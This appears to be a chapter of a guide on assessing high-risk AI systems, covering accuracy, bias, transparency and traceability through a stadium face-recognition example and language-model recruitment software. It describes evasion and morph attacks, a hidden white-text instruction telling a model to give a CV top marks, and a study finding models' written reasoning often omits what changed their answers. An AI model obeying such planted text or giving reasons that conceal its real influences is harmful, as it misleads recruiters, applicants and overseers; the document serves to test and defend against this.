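The ranking of algorithms depends on what they are used for. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reported that rankings of age-estimation software change with the weight given to each age, the image resolution and the age threshold.

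According to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026), NIST began requiring new entrants to its face search test in October 2026 to first reach a minimum accuracy at comparing pairs of photographs. This keeps out weak algorithms, but meeting this requirement is very little evidence that an algorithm is suitable for use at a particular stadium.

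### Poor light, new cameras and deliberate attack

Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on pose, light, blur, resolution and other conditions. In one example, the head may tilt up or down by no more than five degrees, but a camera four metres up looks down at about 25 degrees on a visitor five metres away. Leading algorithms can cope with much larger angles. In Grother's demonstration with ten algorithms, a photograph of him at an angle of 55 degrees still retrieved his 2004 portrait from a collection of 12 million other people. But the demonstration used only one man's face, and the software company's model may not be among the leading algorithms.

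To test robustness, the assessor changes one condition at a time, such as by dimming the light or moving the camera, and measures both kinds of error again. It then repeats the measurements under combinations of changes likely to occur together. It should decide beforehand how much deterioration is acceptable.

These trials need to count false alerts as well as misses, because poor photographs, such as those with a dark or blurred face, can increase both. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score against a different person, and a case in which both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera. NIST says that the effect of poor photographs on false alerts depends on the algorithm and that researchers do not yet fully understand it.

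Software that rates image quality cannot replace these trials. Singal (2026) reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that low image quality scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency.

Small equipment changes can affect test data more than expected. Mansfield and Wayman recall a speech-recording project in which somebody took the equipment apart halfway through and rebuilt it from the original wiring diagram. The recordings sounded slightly different afterwards, which divided the data into two sets and complicated the analysis. If the stadium company replaces its cameras, the assessor should at least repeat a small part of the test.

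The ISO/IEC biometric standard excludes people who try to defeat a system. Grother separates spoofing, in which an attacker tries to match somebody else, from evasion, in which people try not to match their own photograph. Evasion is the main concern in the stadium. The Rule of 3 does not help here because it applies only when the test cases resemble those in use, and an attacker looks for a case that makes the system fail. Results from 3,000 ordinary visitors provide no evidence about a scarf designed to confuse the model. The test report should instead list the methods the testers tried, how often each worked, and how much time and access to the model the testers had.

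Testers should include attack methods that the company has not seen. According to Grother, software that examines a single picture can detect morphs (pictures that blend two faces so that both people match) made with a tool it was trained on, but this ability does not carry over to new tools. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures how often such detectors miss morphs and how often they wrongly flag genuine photographs. A stadium test also needs both measures, because a detector that treated every scarf as an attack would catch every attacker wearing one but would also flag many ordinary spectators in winter.

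### Testing for bias

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a system much like the stadium's to spot alleged shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, false matches led to confrontations with customers and a search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators noted higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

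Poor photography can cause a face recognition system to miss people from some groups more often than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites dim light, which underexposes dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Rates of false alerts differ between groups even with good portraits, for instance because the training data contained too few people from a group. The assessor therefore cannot accept better lighting as a complete remedy for bias.

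In NIST's tests, one algorithm raised false alerts about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another raised them no more than three times as often. The list contained 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which gave the algorithms more chances to confuse them, but this explains only a small part of the larger gap. Singal (September 2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences remained in the latest results for comparing pairs of photographs.

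The make-up of the list can reverse the result of a bias test. Suppose the stadium model wrongly matches two different men in 3 of every million comparisons between men, wrongly matches two different women in 15 of every million comparisons between women, and never matches a man with a woman. With 270 men and 30 women on the list, the false alert rate is 0.81 per 1,000 searches for men and 0.45 for women, so men appear worse off. If another stadium uses the same model with a list of 150 men and 150 women, the rates are 0.45 for men and 2.25 for women. The assessor should therefore test several realistic lists and also report the error rate per comparison.

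The choice of groups is just as important. NIST divides its results for pairs of photographs into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. An assessor who wanted 3,000 searches in each group would need 150,000, but one who used only six groups could miss a severe problem. For one algorithm NIST tested, the false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A comparison of all men with all women would have shown a much smaller difference.

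NIST recommends setting the threshold according to the group with the most false alerts. This protects that group, but the system then misses more banned people in every group. The assessor would have to retest for misses at the new threshold.

### When two fairness measures disagree

Suppose the system has a false alert rate of one per 1,000 searches for both men and women and finds 90% of banned people of either sex. By the common measure of equal error rates, it is fair. Over ten matches, its alerts might look like this:

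| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Visits by banned people | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | About 300 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 38% | 15% |

Another common measure requires alerts to be equally reliable for each group. By that measure, the same system treats women worse, because an alert about a woman is much more likely to be wrong. This happens because a smaller share of the women are banned, so there are fewer correct alerts relative to false ones.

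To make the alerts equally reliable, the company would have to cut false alerts about women from 100 to 30 without losing any correct ones. Men would then have more than three times the false alert rate of women, so the system would fail the first measure. When the groups contain different shares of banned people, a system with equal error rates can satisfy both measures only if it raises no false alerts.

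The assessor therefore has to choose a measure and justify the choice. For the stadium, equal false alert rates seem more important, because they mean that an innocent woman and an innocent man run the same risk of a false alert at each match. The reliability of alerts still matters, because operators who learn that most alerts about women are wrong may start dismissing these alerts without looking.

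False alerts and misses conflict in a similar way. NIST shows that a single threshold can produce more false alerts in one group and more misses in another. When a stadium screens for banned people, a miss benefits the banned person while a false alert harms a bystander, so it would be odd to treat them as cancelling out.

Summary figures can also be misleading. ISO/IEC 19795-10, a 2024 standard for measuring differences between groups, requires two such figures, according to NIST. One divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Both measure only how equal the rates are. A system with 0.9 false alerts per 1,000 searches for women and 0.5 for men would score better on both than a system with 0.1 and 0.01, even though the second system produces fewer false alerts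 for both groups. An assessor should report each group's actual error rate beside any summary figure.

### Systems whose outputs vary

Rerunning a test of the stadium model on stored footage should give an identical result, but recruitment software built on a language model might shortlist an applicant in one run and reject the same CV in the next. For such software, the assessor can check whether measured properties stay stable across runs, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, but has to set the number of runs and the tolerance in advance.

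Suppose recruiters have marked 1,000 CVs as suitable or unsuitable, and the software agrees with them 82% of the time. The assessor could run all the CVs ten times and require each run's agreement rate to be within two percentage points of the average. A test on 1,000 different CVs needs a wider tolerance, since two such samples can easily differ by three percentage points by chance. After ten runs, the sample size is still 1,000 applicants, not 10,000.

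Average results can stay stable between runs while individual decisions change. The software might shortlist 200 applicants in each run, but half of them could be different people each time. The agreement rate might hardly move, even though luck would decide the outcome for many applicants. It makes sense to set a second limit on the share of applicants whose result changes between runs.

A laboratory can often make outputs repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number for the software's random choices. Bisconti and Galisai point out that fixing the seed often fails to reproduce real use, where workloads vary and providers update their models. They suggest that providers declare which components vary and supply a packaged test environment that outsiders can run. The assessor could then check the provider's figures with a fixed seed and repeat the test with the settings that customers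 use.

### When the system contains a large language model

A language model may respond differently when the same facts are reworded, so an assessor of recruitment software should present each applicant's details in several formats and phrasings. Bisconti and Galisai consider single scores too fragile for such models and want groups of tests that vary the instructions, add simple tools and simulate misuse. Their white paper has no experiments of its own, so it does not show how many variations are enough.

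Published test questions are risky because the model may have been trained on them. The recruitment company may be unable to check this if another company developed the model and does not disclose the training data. Newly written test cases are safer. The test report should also name the exact version of the model tested, because the developer may replace that version without any action by the recruitment company.

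Random variation complicates bias tests. An assessor might submit 500 CVs twice, changing only the name from a typical man's to a typical woman's, and find that 60 decisions change. These changes could be due to chance, so the assessor should also submit the same CVs twice without changing anything. If about 60 decisions change then too, the number of changes alone is not evidence of bias, but their direction may be. If 40 of the 60 decisions that changed with the name favoured the man's version and 20 favoured the woman's, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

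Attacks can be very simple. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text for the model to give the CV top marks. The assessor can add such instructions to unsuitable CVs and count how many of those CVs reach the shortlist.

If the software also writes reasons for its decisions, somebody has to judge them. Using another language model is cheap, but adding more AI judges seems to help little. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine of them were worth about two independent votes. The assessor should have people grade a random sample of the reasons, and should report how often their grades differ from the AI judge's.

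### Published methods and what they leave open

Assessors can use existing documents and standards for some of this work. The table combines the documents above with the international standards that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026.

| Document or programme | Status | Subject | What the assessor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Published in 2021 | Planning, measuring and reporting biometric tests | The acceptance criterion and the test conditions |
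| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Published in 2024 | Differences between groups in biometric tests | Which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept |
| ISO/IEC 5152 | Published in 2024 | Estimating rare false matches from small samples | Whether the extrapolation is credible for the people concerned |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Published | Robustness of neural networks | Which disturbances matter and how much deterioration to accept |
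| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Published in 2024 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Which fairness measure suits the use |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Under development | Performance measures for classification and similar tasks | Which errors matter most and their limits |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Under development | Testing of AI | The test cases and limits for the particular system |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Under development | Evaluation of language-processing systems | The same, including how to judge free text |
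| NIST face recognition tests | Running | Comparison of algorithms on NIST's own photographs | Whether the photographs and threshold resemble the intended use |

The biometric standard is the most useful of these for the stadium. It contains requirements on test size, but a contents list from DIN shows that the Rule of 3 and the Rule of 30 are in an informative annex, so they are guidance. An assessor who tests 300 people ten times each may be able to defend that choice under the standard, as long as the report clearly states the number of people.

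The robustness series includes formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that no disturbance up to a certain size can change a model's output. A proof covers every disturbance of the kind it describes, which no number of trials can do. However, the disturbance has to be described mathematically, which is much easier for a slight change in brightness than for a fan's face paint.

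## Checking transparency

The stadium's operators are supposed to catch false alerts, but they can do so only if they know what an alert means. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Transparent" can mean that the provider has supplied the required information, that the information is true, or that its readers can act on it. An assessor should check each of these separately, because the stadium's instructions could be complete but wrong, or correct but incomprehensible.

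The law supports all of these checks. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires instructions for use to be complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers, among other things. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is less demanding. It defines transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information about a system, so a system could count as transparent even if its deployers didn't understand the instructions.

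### Whether the information exists

A checklist is enough for this part. The assessor splits Article 13 into separate items and looks for each one in the instructions.

| Article 13 item | What the stadium instructions should contain |
|---|---|
| Identity of the provider | The software company's name and contact details |
| Intended purpose | Helping an operator recognise banned people, not refusing entry automatically |
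| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what affects them | False alert and miss rates at a threshold of 0.80, and how much dim light changes them |
| Circumstances that create risks, including foreseeable misuse | What happens if somebody lowers the threshold to 0.65 |
| Information for explaining and interpreting outputs, where applicable | What a similarity score means, and that it is not a probability |
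| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Error rates by sex, age and skin colour |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | The smallest usable face, the camera height, and the maximum age of photographs on the list |
| Changes planned in advance, if any | What the monthly updates may alter |
| Human oversight measures | How two people separately confirm a match |
| Hardware, lifetime and maintenance | The computers needed, and how often to clean and realign the cameras |
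| Logs, where relevant | How to collect and read them |

Several items apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", so the provider has room to omit them. The assessor should fail any item that is missing without a good reason. The provider of a face recognition system, for example, is unlikely to have a good reason to omit error rates by group. An entry such as "accuracy: high" should also fail, because Article 13 requires the level and the metric.

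Developers often omit unflattering information when no law requires them to disclose it. Many publish a model card, a short description of a model's purpose, performance and limits. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the cards it reviewed gave the intended uses, fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses, and none covered explainability. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword search on 18 popular cards and found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Model cards are voluntary and mostly describe general models rather than high-risk products, so instructions written under Article 13 may well be better. Still, these gaps suggest that an assessor should first check what the instructions say about limitations, inappropriate uses and explainability.

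ISO/IEC 12792 helps an assessor find subjects that Article 13 mentions only in general terms. It sorts information into four levels (context, system, model and data set) and has separate entries for functional limitations, uses the provider rules out, and comparison with alternative systems. A stadium company, for example, might want to know whether the software finds more banned people than stewards with printed photographs do. However, the standard does not specify which entries a provider must complete for the AI Act. The European standards organisations have adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 12792, but the Commission has not cited it, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

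The draft standard prEN 18229-2 is supposed to supply the requirements. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggested using the ISO/IEC taxonomy as a foundation, if the published version covered enough, and adding rules on the scope and structure of the documents and the criteria they must meet. CEN/CENELEC's summary of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, mentions requirements and guidance for providers in any sector but gives no criteria. In November, VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described the standard as a draft, so providers cannot yet rely on it, although assessors can use it to look for gaps.

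For now, the most practical aid may be DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), which works through a set of guiding questions, such as who the information is for, and applies them to Article 13. In the stadium, the IT department needs the hardware specifications, and the operators need to know what a score of 0.83 means. A 200-page manual can contain both and still be too long for operators to use in the control room.

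### Whether the information is true

The assessor marks every statement in the instructions that a test could contradict, such as "fewer than one false alert per 1,000 searches". For each, the assessor looks for a result from the same software version, at the same threshold and under the stated conditions. A checklist reviewer would accept the example because it gives a level of accuracy, without checking whether it is true.

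Suppose the assessor runs 3,000 independent searches. Under the Rule of 3 from accuracy testing, zero false alerts would support the claim. Seven or more would be good evidence that the claim is false, because if the true rate were exactly one per 1,000, the assessor would expect three false alerts and would see seven or more only about 3% of the time. One to six would be inconclusive, and the company would then have to fund a fresh, larger test or state a higher rate that it can support.

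The assessor should also start from the test reports and check that the instructions disclose the results. Suppose the reports show that the miss rate rises from 5% to 20% in dim light, and the only warning in the instructions is that "lighting may affect performance". The warning is true, but it doesn't tell the stadium company that the system misses one banned person in five on a dark evening. An assessor could fail the instructions as incomplete, even though the checklist item on lighting is ticked.

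Monthly updates can also leave the instructions out of date, so the assessor should ask who checks them against each new version. The company should fail this check if it has no answer.

### Whether operators can use it

Accurate instructions can still mislead operators. An operator who reads that 99.999% of the original model's comparisons are correct may trust every alert, although about 96% of alerts are false. The only reliable way to find such misunderstandings is to give operators the instructions and watch what they do.

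For the stadium, the assessor could recruit 60 people with the same background as the control room staff, including some temporary workers, and give only half of them the instructions, with as much time to read them as they would get at work. All 60 would then answer a few questions: Does a score of 0.83 mean an 83% chance that this is the banned person? Out of 25 alerts, roughly how many are genuine? Who has to confirm a match before a steward goes out?

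Next, everyone decides on 60 alerts made from footage of volunteers, one every 45 seconds, the average pace on a busy match day. Of these, 48 are false and 12 are genuine. A realistic mixture would contain only two or three genuine alerts, too few to measure how often operators dismiss them. However, adding more may make operators more likely to believe an alert, so the test probably overstates wrongful stops and understates missed people.

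The limit on wrongful stops should come from the risk assessment. If the company tolerates two wrongful stops per match and expects 120 false alerts, the control room may accept no more than 1.7% of those alerts. Since two people must confirm each alert separately, the assessor can let everyone decide alone and combine the answers in pairs afterwards. The instructions and display together fail if pairs who read the instructions accept more than 1.7% of the false alerts, or if they dismiss more genuine alerts than a second limit allows, which the company might set at 10%. The assessor could also fail the instructions if more than three of the 30 readers think the score is a probability. The provider has to propose all these limits before the test, and the assessor has to accept them.

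The group without instructions helps locate the problem. If both groups exceed the limit by the same amount, the instructions are not helping. If the readers answer the questions correctly but still accept too many false alerts, the problem is probably the display or the pace of work, and rewriting the manual will not help. Article 13 also covers that case, because it requires the provider to design the system itself for transparency.

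Thirty readers are enough to find common misunderstandings, but not rare ones. If none of them makes a particular mistake, up to about 10% of all operators might still make it.

### Testing an explanation of a single alert

Some systems explain individual outputs. Suppose the stadium display adds a heat map, a coloured layer over the visitor's face that marks the areas that supposedly raised the score. The map may look convincing but misrepresent what the model used.

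In a deletion test, the tester removes the features that an explanation calls important and runs the model again. If they really mattered, the score should fall. Here is an invented result for one alert, using two explanation methods that each mark 10% of the picture:

| What the tester covers | Similarity score | Alert at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | Yes |
| The eyes and nose, marked by method A | 0.83 | Yes |
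| The club cap, marked by method B | 0.62 | No |
| Random patches of the same size, average of 20 | 0.84 | Yes |

Covering the eyes and nose lowers the score by 0.03, hardly more than the 0.02 for random patches. Covering the cap lowers it by 0.24 and cancels the alert. Method B therefore explains this alert better, and it shows that the model matched two men partly because they wear the same cap. Most operators would probably prefer method A, since people expect a face recognition system to use the eyes.

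One alert proves little, so the tester should repeat the test on several hundred and decide in advance by how much an explanation must outperform random patches. The test has two known weaknesses. A picture with a grey square is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the square itself, and the random patches correct for this only in part. Also, if two features carry the same information, covering one may not change the score because the model can still use the other. A small fall is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

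A simulation test measures what people learn from explanations. One group of operators studies 20 alerts with heat maps, and another studies the same alerts without them. Both groups then predict whether the system will raise an alert for each of 40 new pairs of pictures. Neither group sees heat maps at this stage, because they might give the answer away. If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 60%, people learned something about the system from the heat maps. If both are right about 60% of the time, the heat maps did not help. A good result does not show that operators will notice when the system is wrong, because someone can correctly predict a false alert and still believe it.

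Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 people who use such methods in their work, 21 of whom said they often met this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) still treats conflicting explanations of the same model and case as a common finding. A provider could try several methods and show the assessor whichever makes the model look most sensible. The assessor should therefore ask which methods the provider tried, and run the deletion test on the one whose explanations operators will see.

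### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who also received a written explanation followed the advice more often than those who didn't, but they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

Their decisions still improved on average, because the AI was usually right. In the stadium, most alerts are false, so an explanation that only makes operators more willing to believe an alert would do harm.

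In the same experiment, some participants saw two separate assessments behind the advice, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two agreed, although the AI was designed to be equally accurate whether they agreed or not. Disagreement did not change people's decisions. Stadium operators might make a similar mistake if the display showed that two cameras had matched the same visitor. Both cameras feed the same model, which may confuse the same two faces twice.

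Explanations that point to evidence may be less risky. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with the help of an AI. One group saw no explanation, and the other two saw explanations of either the AI's verdict or its uncertainty, based on extracts from the evidence. The groups with explanations did not follow wrong advice significantly more often than the group without. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, also found no significant difference in overall reliance, although people rated the explanations as useful. An experiment with roughly 200 participants in three groups could have missed a modest effect. Still, the gap between perceived usefulness and effect on decisions is a good reason not to accept a satisfaction survey as proof of transparency.

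The effect of explanations also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies, including one task in which people recovered from the AI's errors least often when they saw explanations from a language model and most often when they saw predicted probabilities, though the differences were not statistically significant. In another task, explanations gave the best results for both correct and incorrect outputs. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise wrong answers, while misleading pictures and text together led them further astray.

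These experiments justify testing each explanation on the people and task concerned, since they do not support assuming that a given explanation helps or harms. They also justify counting decisions on correct and incorrect alerts separately, because a single accuracy figure can rise just because people follow the alerts more often.

There is less evidence on whether documentation helps people catch errors. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a full impact assessment report or a short card with the main risks and benefits, then asked them to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers designed the card themselves, and they did not test whether it helps people notice that an alert is wrong.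 Still, the result suggests that the software company should give operators one clear page in addition to the manual. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", so "24 out of 25 alerts are false" may be easier to understand than a percentage.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Recruitment software built on a language model can write a fluent explanation of why it rejected an applicant. That explanation is also output from the same model, and may omit the factors that led to the rejection.

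In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures may be quite different for current ones. The test remains useful because it needs no access to the model's parameters.

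An assessor of recruitment software could add a note to 100 unsuitable CVs saying that another recruiter liked the applicant. Suppose the software shortlists 40 of these CVs, compared with five when the assessor resubmits the originals unchanged. Suppose also that its written reasons mention the note for only ten of the 40. Chance may account for about five of the other 30, so the reasons omit what changed the decision in roughly 25 cases.

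Such reasons can still be of some use. If the software rejects an applicant for lacking a driving licence, the recruiter can check this against the CV. But the recruiter cannot conclude that the applicant's age or name played no part. A provider that presents the written reasons as evidence of fair treatment should fail unless it has tests of the decisions themselves.

### Whether documentation is enough

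Some providers will argue that good documentation satisfies Article 13. Most of the article lists what the documentation must contain, and two assessors can check that list in much the same way, whereas the result of a test with operators depends on who takes part and how tired they are. The provider also does not employ the operators, and it seems unfair to fail a product because a stadium hires careless staff. VDE points out that notified bodies and authorities also rely on the documentation for assessments and market surveillance.

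The opposing view is that only a test with users can show whether a system is transparent, because information has no effect if nobody can act on it. The wording of Article 13 favours this view, since it requires instructions that deployers can understand and a system whose output they can interpret. The experiments also favour it, because explanations that users find convincing or satisfying do not reliably lead to better decisions.

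A user test cannot replace the other checks. If the instructions give a false error rate, operators will be misinformed even if they understand the instructions fully. A test with 60 people is also harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company, although a dozen participants would be enough to reveal the worst misunderstandings.

The reasonable amount of user testing probably depends on what the provider expects users to do. When an engineer builds a component into a larger product and tests it again, accurate documentation may be enough. In the stadium example, the software company assumes in its risk assessment that operators will reject nearly all false alerts. That is a claim about human performance, and the company should have to support it with a test, as it does for its claims about the model.

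## Checking traceability

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a decision from records. For example, a visitor might complain in June that a steward led her out of the stadium in March because the face recognition system had mistaken her for a banned person. To investigate, someone would need the picture that raised the alert, the photograph it matched, the model version, the threshold, and the names of the people who confirmed the match.

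Records of single decisions are of little use without a history of the system. A score of 0.83 can mean different things in different versions of the model, so the investigator has to know which version and settings the stadium used that day. If that version makes mistakes about women unusually often, the investigator will want to know where its training photographs came from. If the company has changed the model since March, someone has to check whether the fault is still there.

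The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1 has a narrower aim. For Article 12 of the AI Act, CEN/CENELEC define traceability as being able to verify from the logs that a system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could show that without explaining why a steward stopped a particular visitor. But Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. For a system that singles out individuals, this should include tracing individual decisions.

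### What the logs must contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify new risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article doesn't specify which fields to record for most systems, but it requires at least four for remote biometric identification. The table compares these four with the stadium's log.

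| Information | In the stadium's log | In the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each period of use | No | Yes |
| Reference database (the ban list) | No | Yes |
| Picture that led to a match | No | Yes |
| People who verified the match | No | Yes |
| Time of the alert, and camera | Yes | No |
| Software version | Yes | No |
| Score and threshold | Yes | No |
| Operator's decision | Yes | No |

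The stadium's log contains none of the four required items, although it looks thorough. Even the legal minimum is not enough, because it omits the version and the threshold. An assessor can demand both under the general duty, because without them nobody can tell whether the system has changed substantially.

The requirement to record the reference database is also ambiguous. The article does not specify whether the name "ban list" is enough or whether the company must preserve the list as it stood that day. Only a preserved list would help in June, because entries are added and removed over time.

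Two draft standards go further. In prEN 18229-1, an event can be a change in sensor readings, accuracy, security status or data quality. It can also be an expected change that does not happen, such as a camera failing to send its next picture. VDE notes that the provider has to use its risk management to identify which events are worth logging.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, groups the triggers for a log entry by source: operation (software errors, unusual inputs), automated monitoring (suspected attacks, bias, gradual changes in the model's behaviour) and human oversight (manual interventions, audits). It also separates required from recommended fields. The European draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its own requirements, so providers will probably need both. Neither draft was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described them on 5 June.

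In some fields, it is possible to set a fixed minimum for what every system must log. ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft on audit trails for health records, requires at least the user, the patient, the action and the exact time. A common minimum is easier to set for health record systems, which all record the same kind of event, than for high-risk AI systems, where the events can be as different as ranking a CV and matching a face.

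Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs that they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. If the log is on the stadium company's server, the software company may control none of it. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. But a notified body's powers concern the provider, so the assessor should check that the software company's contract gives it access to the stadium's log.

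### Tracing a decision backwards

In a backward trace, the assessor picks a past output and tries to reconstruct how the system produced it. For example, to trace an alert from camera 6 on 14 March at 15:12 with a score of 0.83, the assessor asks for the stored picture and the photograph from the ban list, finds the archived model for that date, and reruns the comparison. The stadium's model always gives the same score to the same pair of pictures, so a result of 0.83 is good evidence that the company has kept the right picture, list entry and model version. A different score, such as 0.71, means that at least one of them is wrong. The assessor then looks up the threshold in the settings history and finds out who confirmed the match and what the steward did.

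The assessor should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as finding every item within two days and reproducing the score to three decimal places. Otherwise a helpful engineer may fill gaps in the records from memory.

In the stadium, the trace could fail because the software deletes each ban on its expiry date, which is otherwise a useful feature. If the ban ended in April, the photograph is gone by June and nobody can repeat the comparison.

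Recruitment software built on a language model is harder to trace because its answers vary between runs. The log needs to include the full text sent to the model, the exact model version, the seed if there is one, and the original output. If another company supplies the model and has withdrawn that version, the assessor can only check that the stored records are complete and consistent.

Before the first sale there are no past decisions to trace, so the assessor can use outputs from the provider's trials, then repeat the check with real alerts at a periodic audit.

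### Tracing an input forwards

A forward trace starts with a known input. The assessor writes down which records it expects, creates the event and then looks for those records. In the stadium, a volunteer whose photograph is on the list could walk past camera 6. The log should then contain the picture, the score, the alert, two separate confirmations and the decision to send a steward.

Some test events should not involve an alert. The assessor could lower the threshold to 0.79 and restore it, add and delete a list entry, and unplug a camera. If the log records only alerts, a reviewer can't distinguish an unplugged camera from a working one that triggered no alerts.

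Assessors can find incomplete records by tracing backward, but they need a known output to start from. Tracing forward can reveal that the system made no record at all, though only for events the assessors thought of.

Both methods also work for training data, where the evidence is in the technical documentation rather than the logs. The assessor can pick a version of the model and ask which photographs it was trained on and where they came from. The assessor can also pick a photograph and ask which versions were trained on it. The company will need that information if it discovers that a batch of photographs was labelled with the wrong names.

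### How many decisions to trace

At 125 alerts per match, 16 matches in six months produce 2,000 alerts, too many for an assessor to trace individually. If 5% of them are untraceable, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one untraceable alert, because the chance that all 59 are traceable is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With a sample of 58, the chance of including one is just under 95%.

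If the assessor reconstructs all 59, it can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the alerts, or 100 of the 2,000, are untraceable. A log in which 1% of alerts are untraceable would still pass this test 55% of the time. To rule out a rate that high, the assessor needs to sample 299 alerts. To allow one failure while keeping the 5% limit, the assessor needs to sample 93.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor samples from all alerts. Sampling only from the log misses any alert that was not recorded there. The assessor should therefore also take some cases from another source, such as the stewards' incident reports, and check whether they appear in the log.

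Faults may also be concentrated in one place. If 40 of the 2,000 alerts come from a camera whose clock is wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none of them. Adding a few alerts from every camera and every software version to the sample is an easy precaution.

The sample excludes banned people whom the system fails to recognise, because they cause no alert and the legal minimum requires the system to record the picture only when there is a match. A traceable decision can also be wrong. The assessor might reconstruct all 59 alerts perfectly and find that 57 were false.

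### Detecting altered records

An operator who accepted a poor match, or a company facing a claim for damages, has a reason to change the record afterwards. Cryptography makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Comparing file sizes is a much weaker way to detect changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that, of 298 web pages whose fingerprints changed between two visits, 294 had the same length as before.

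Fingerprints can also link records into a chain. If record 501 contains the fingerprint of record 500, and record 502 contains that of record 501, changing record 500 alone breaks the link. But somebody who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint, which takes a computer less than a second for 2,000 records.

The stadium company could close this gap by sending the latest fingerprint after each match to an organisation it does not control, which would store it. Because the records are chained, the fingerprint depends on every earlier record, so any later change to those records will produce a mismatch. The assessor can test the arrangement by altering one record in a copy of the log and checking whether the software detects the change. The method does not detect a record that was false when the system wrote it, or a change made before the company sent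 the fingerprint.

Article 12 requires none of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander, in proposing their grades of independence, criticise the article for requiring automatic logs but not tamper-evident ones. The criticism seems justified, because a provider could satisfy the article's wording with a plain text file that its own staff can edit. Fingerprints cost almost nothing, so expense is not a good reason to omit them. The draft European standard has a clause on protecting logs. Until the standard is final, an assessor could argue that the Act's cybersecurity requirement covers the logs.

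### Logs and personal data

A detailed log of the stadium's alerts also stores pictures of people's faces. Since 24 out of 25 alerts are false, about 1,920 of the 2,000 stored pictures show people who are not banned. Those people may need the pictures as evidence if a steward stopped them, but they also have the strongest reason to want the company to delete the pictures.

EU data-protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Article 19 is subject to that law, so its six-month minimum is not absolute. But if a harm is irreversible, the draft CEN/CENELEC standard calls for logs to be kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. It may take years for anyone to notice that recruitment software has been rejecting older applicants, whereas a visitor knows at once that a steward has stopped her.

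To make misses traceable as well, the stadium company would have to store all 40,000 faces from every match, which would be hard to justify for a handful of missed people. Tests with volunteers are a better way to study misses.

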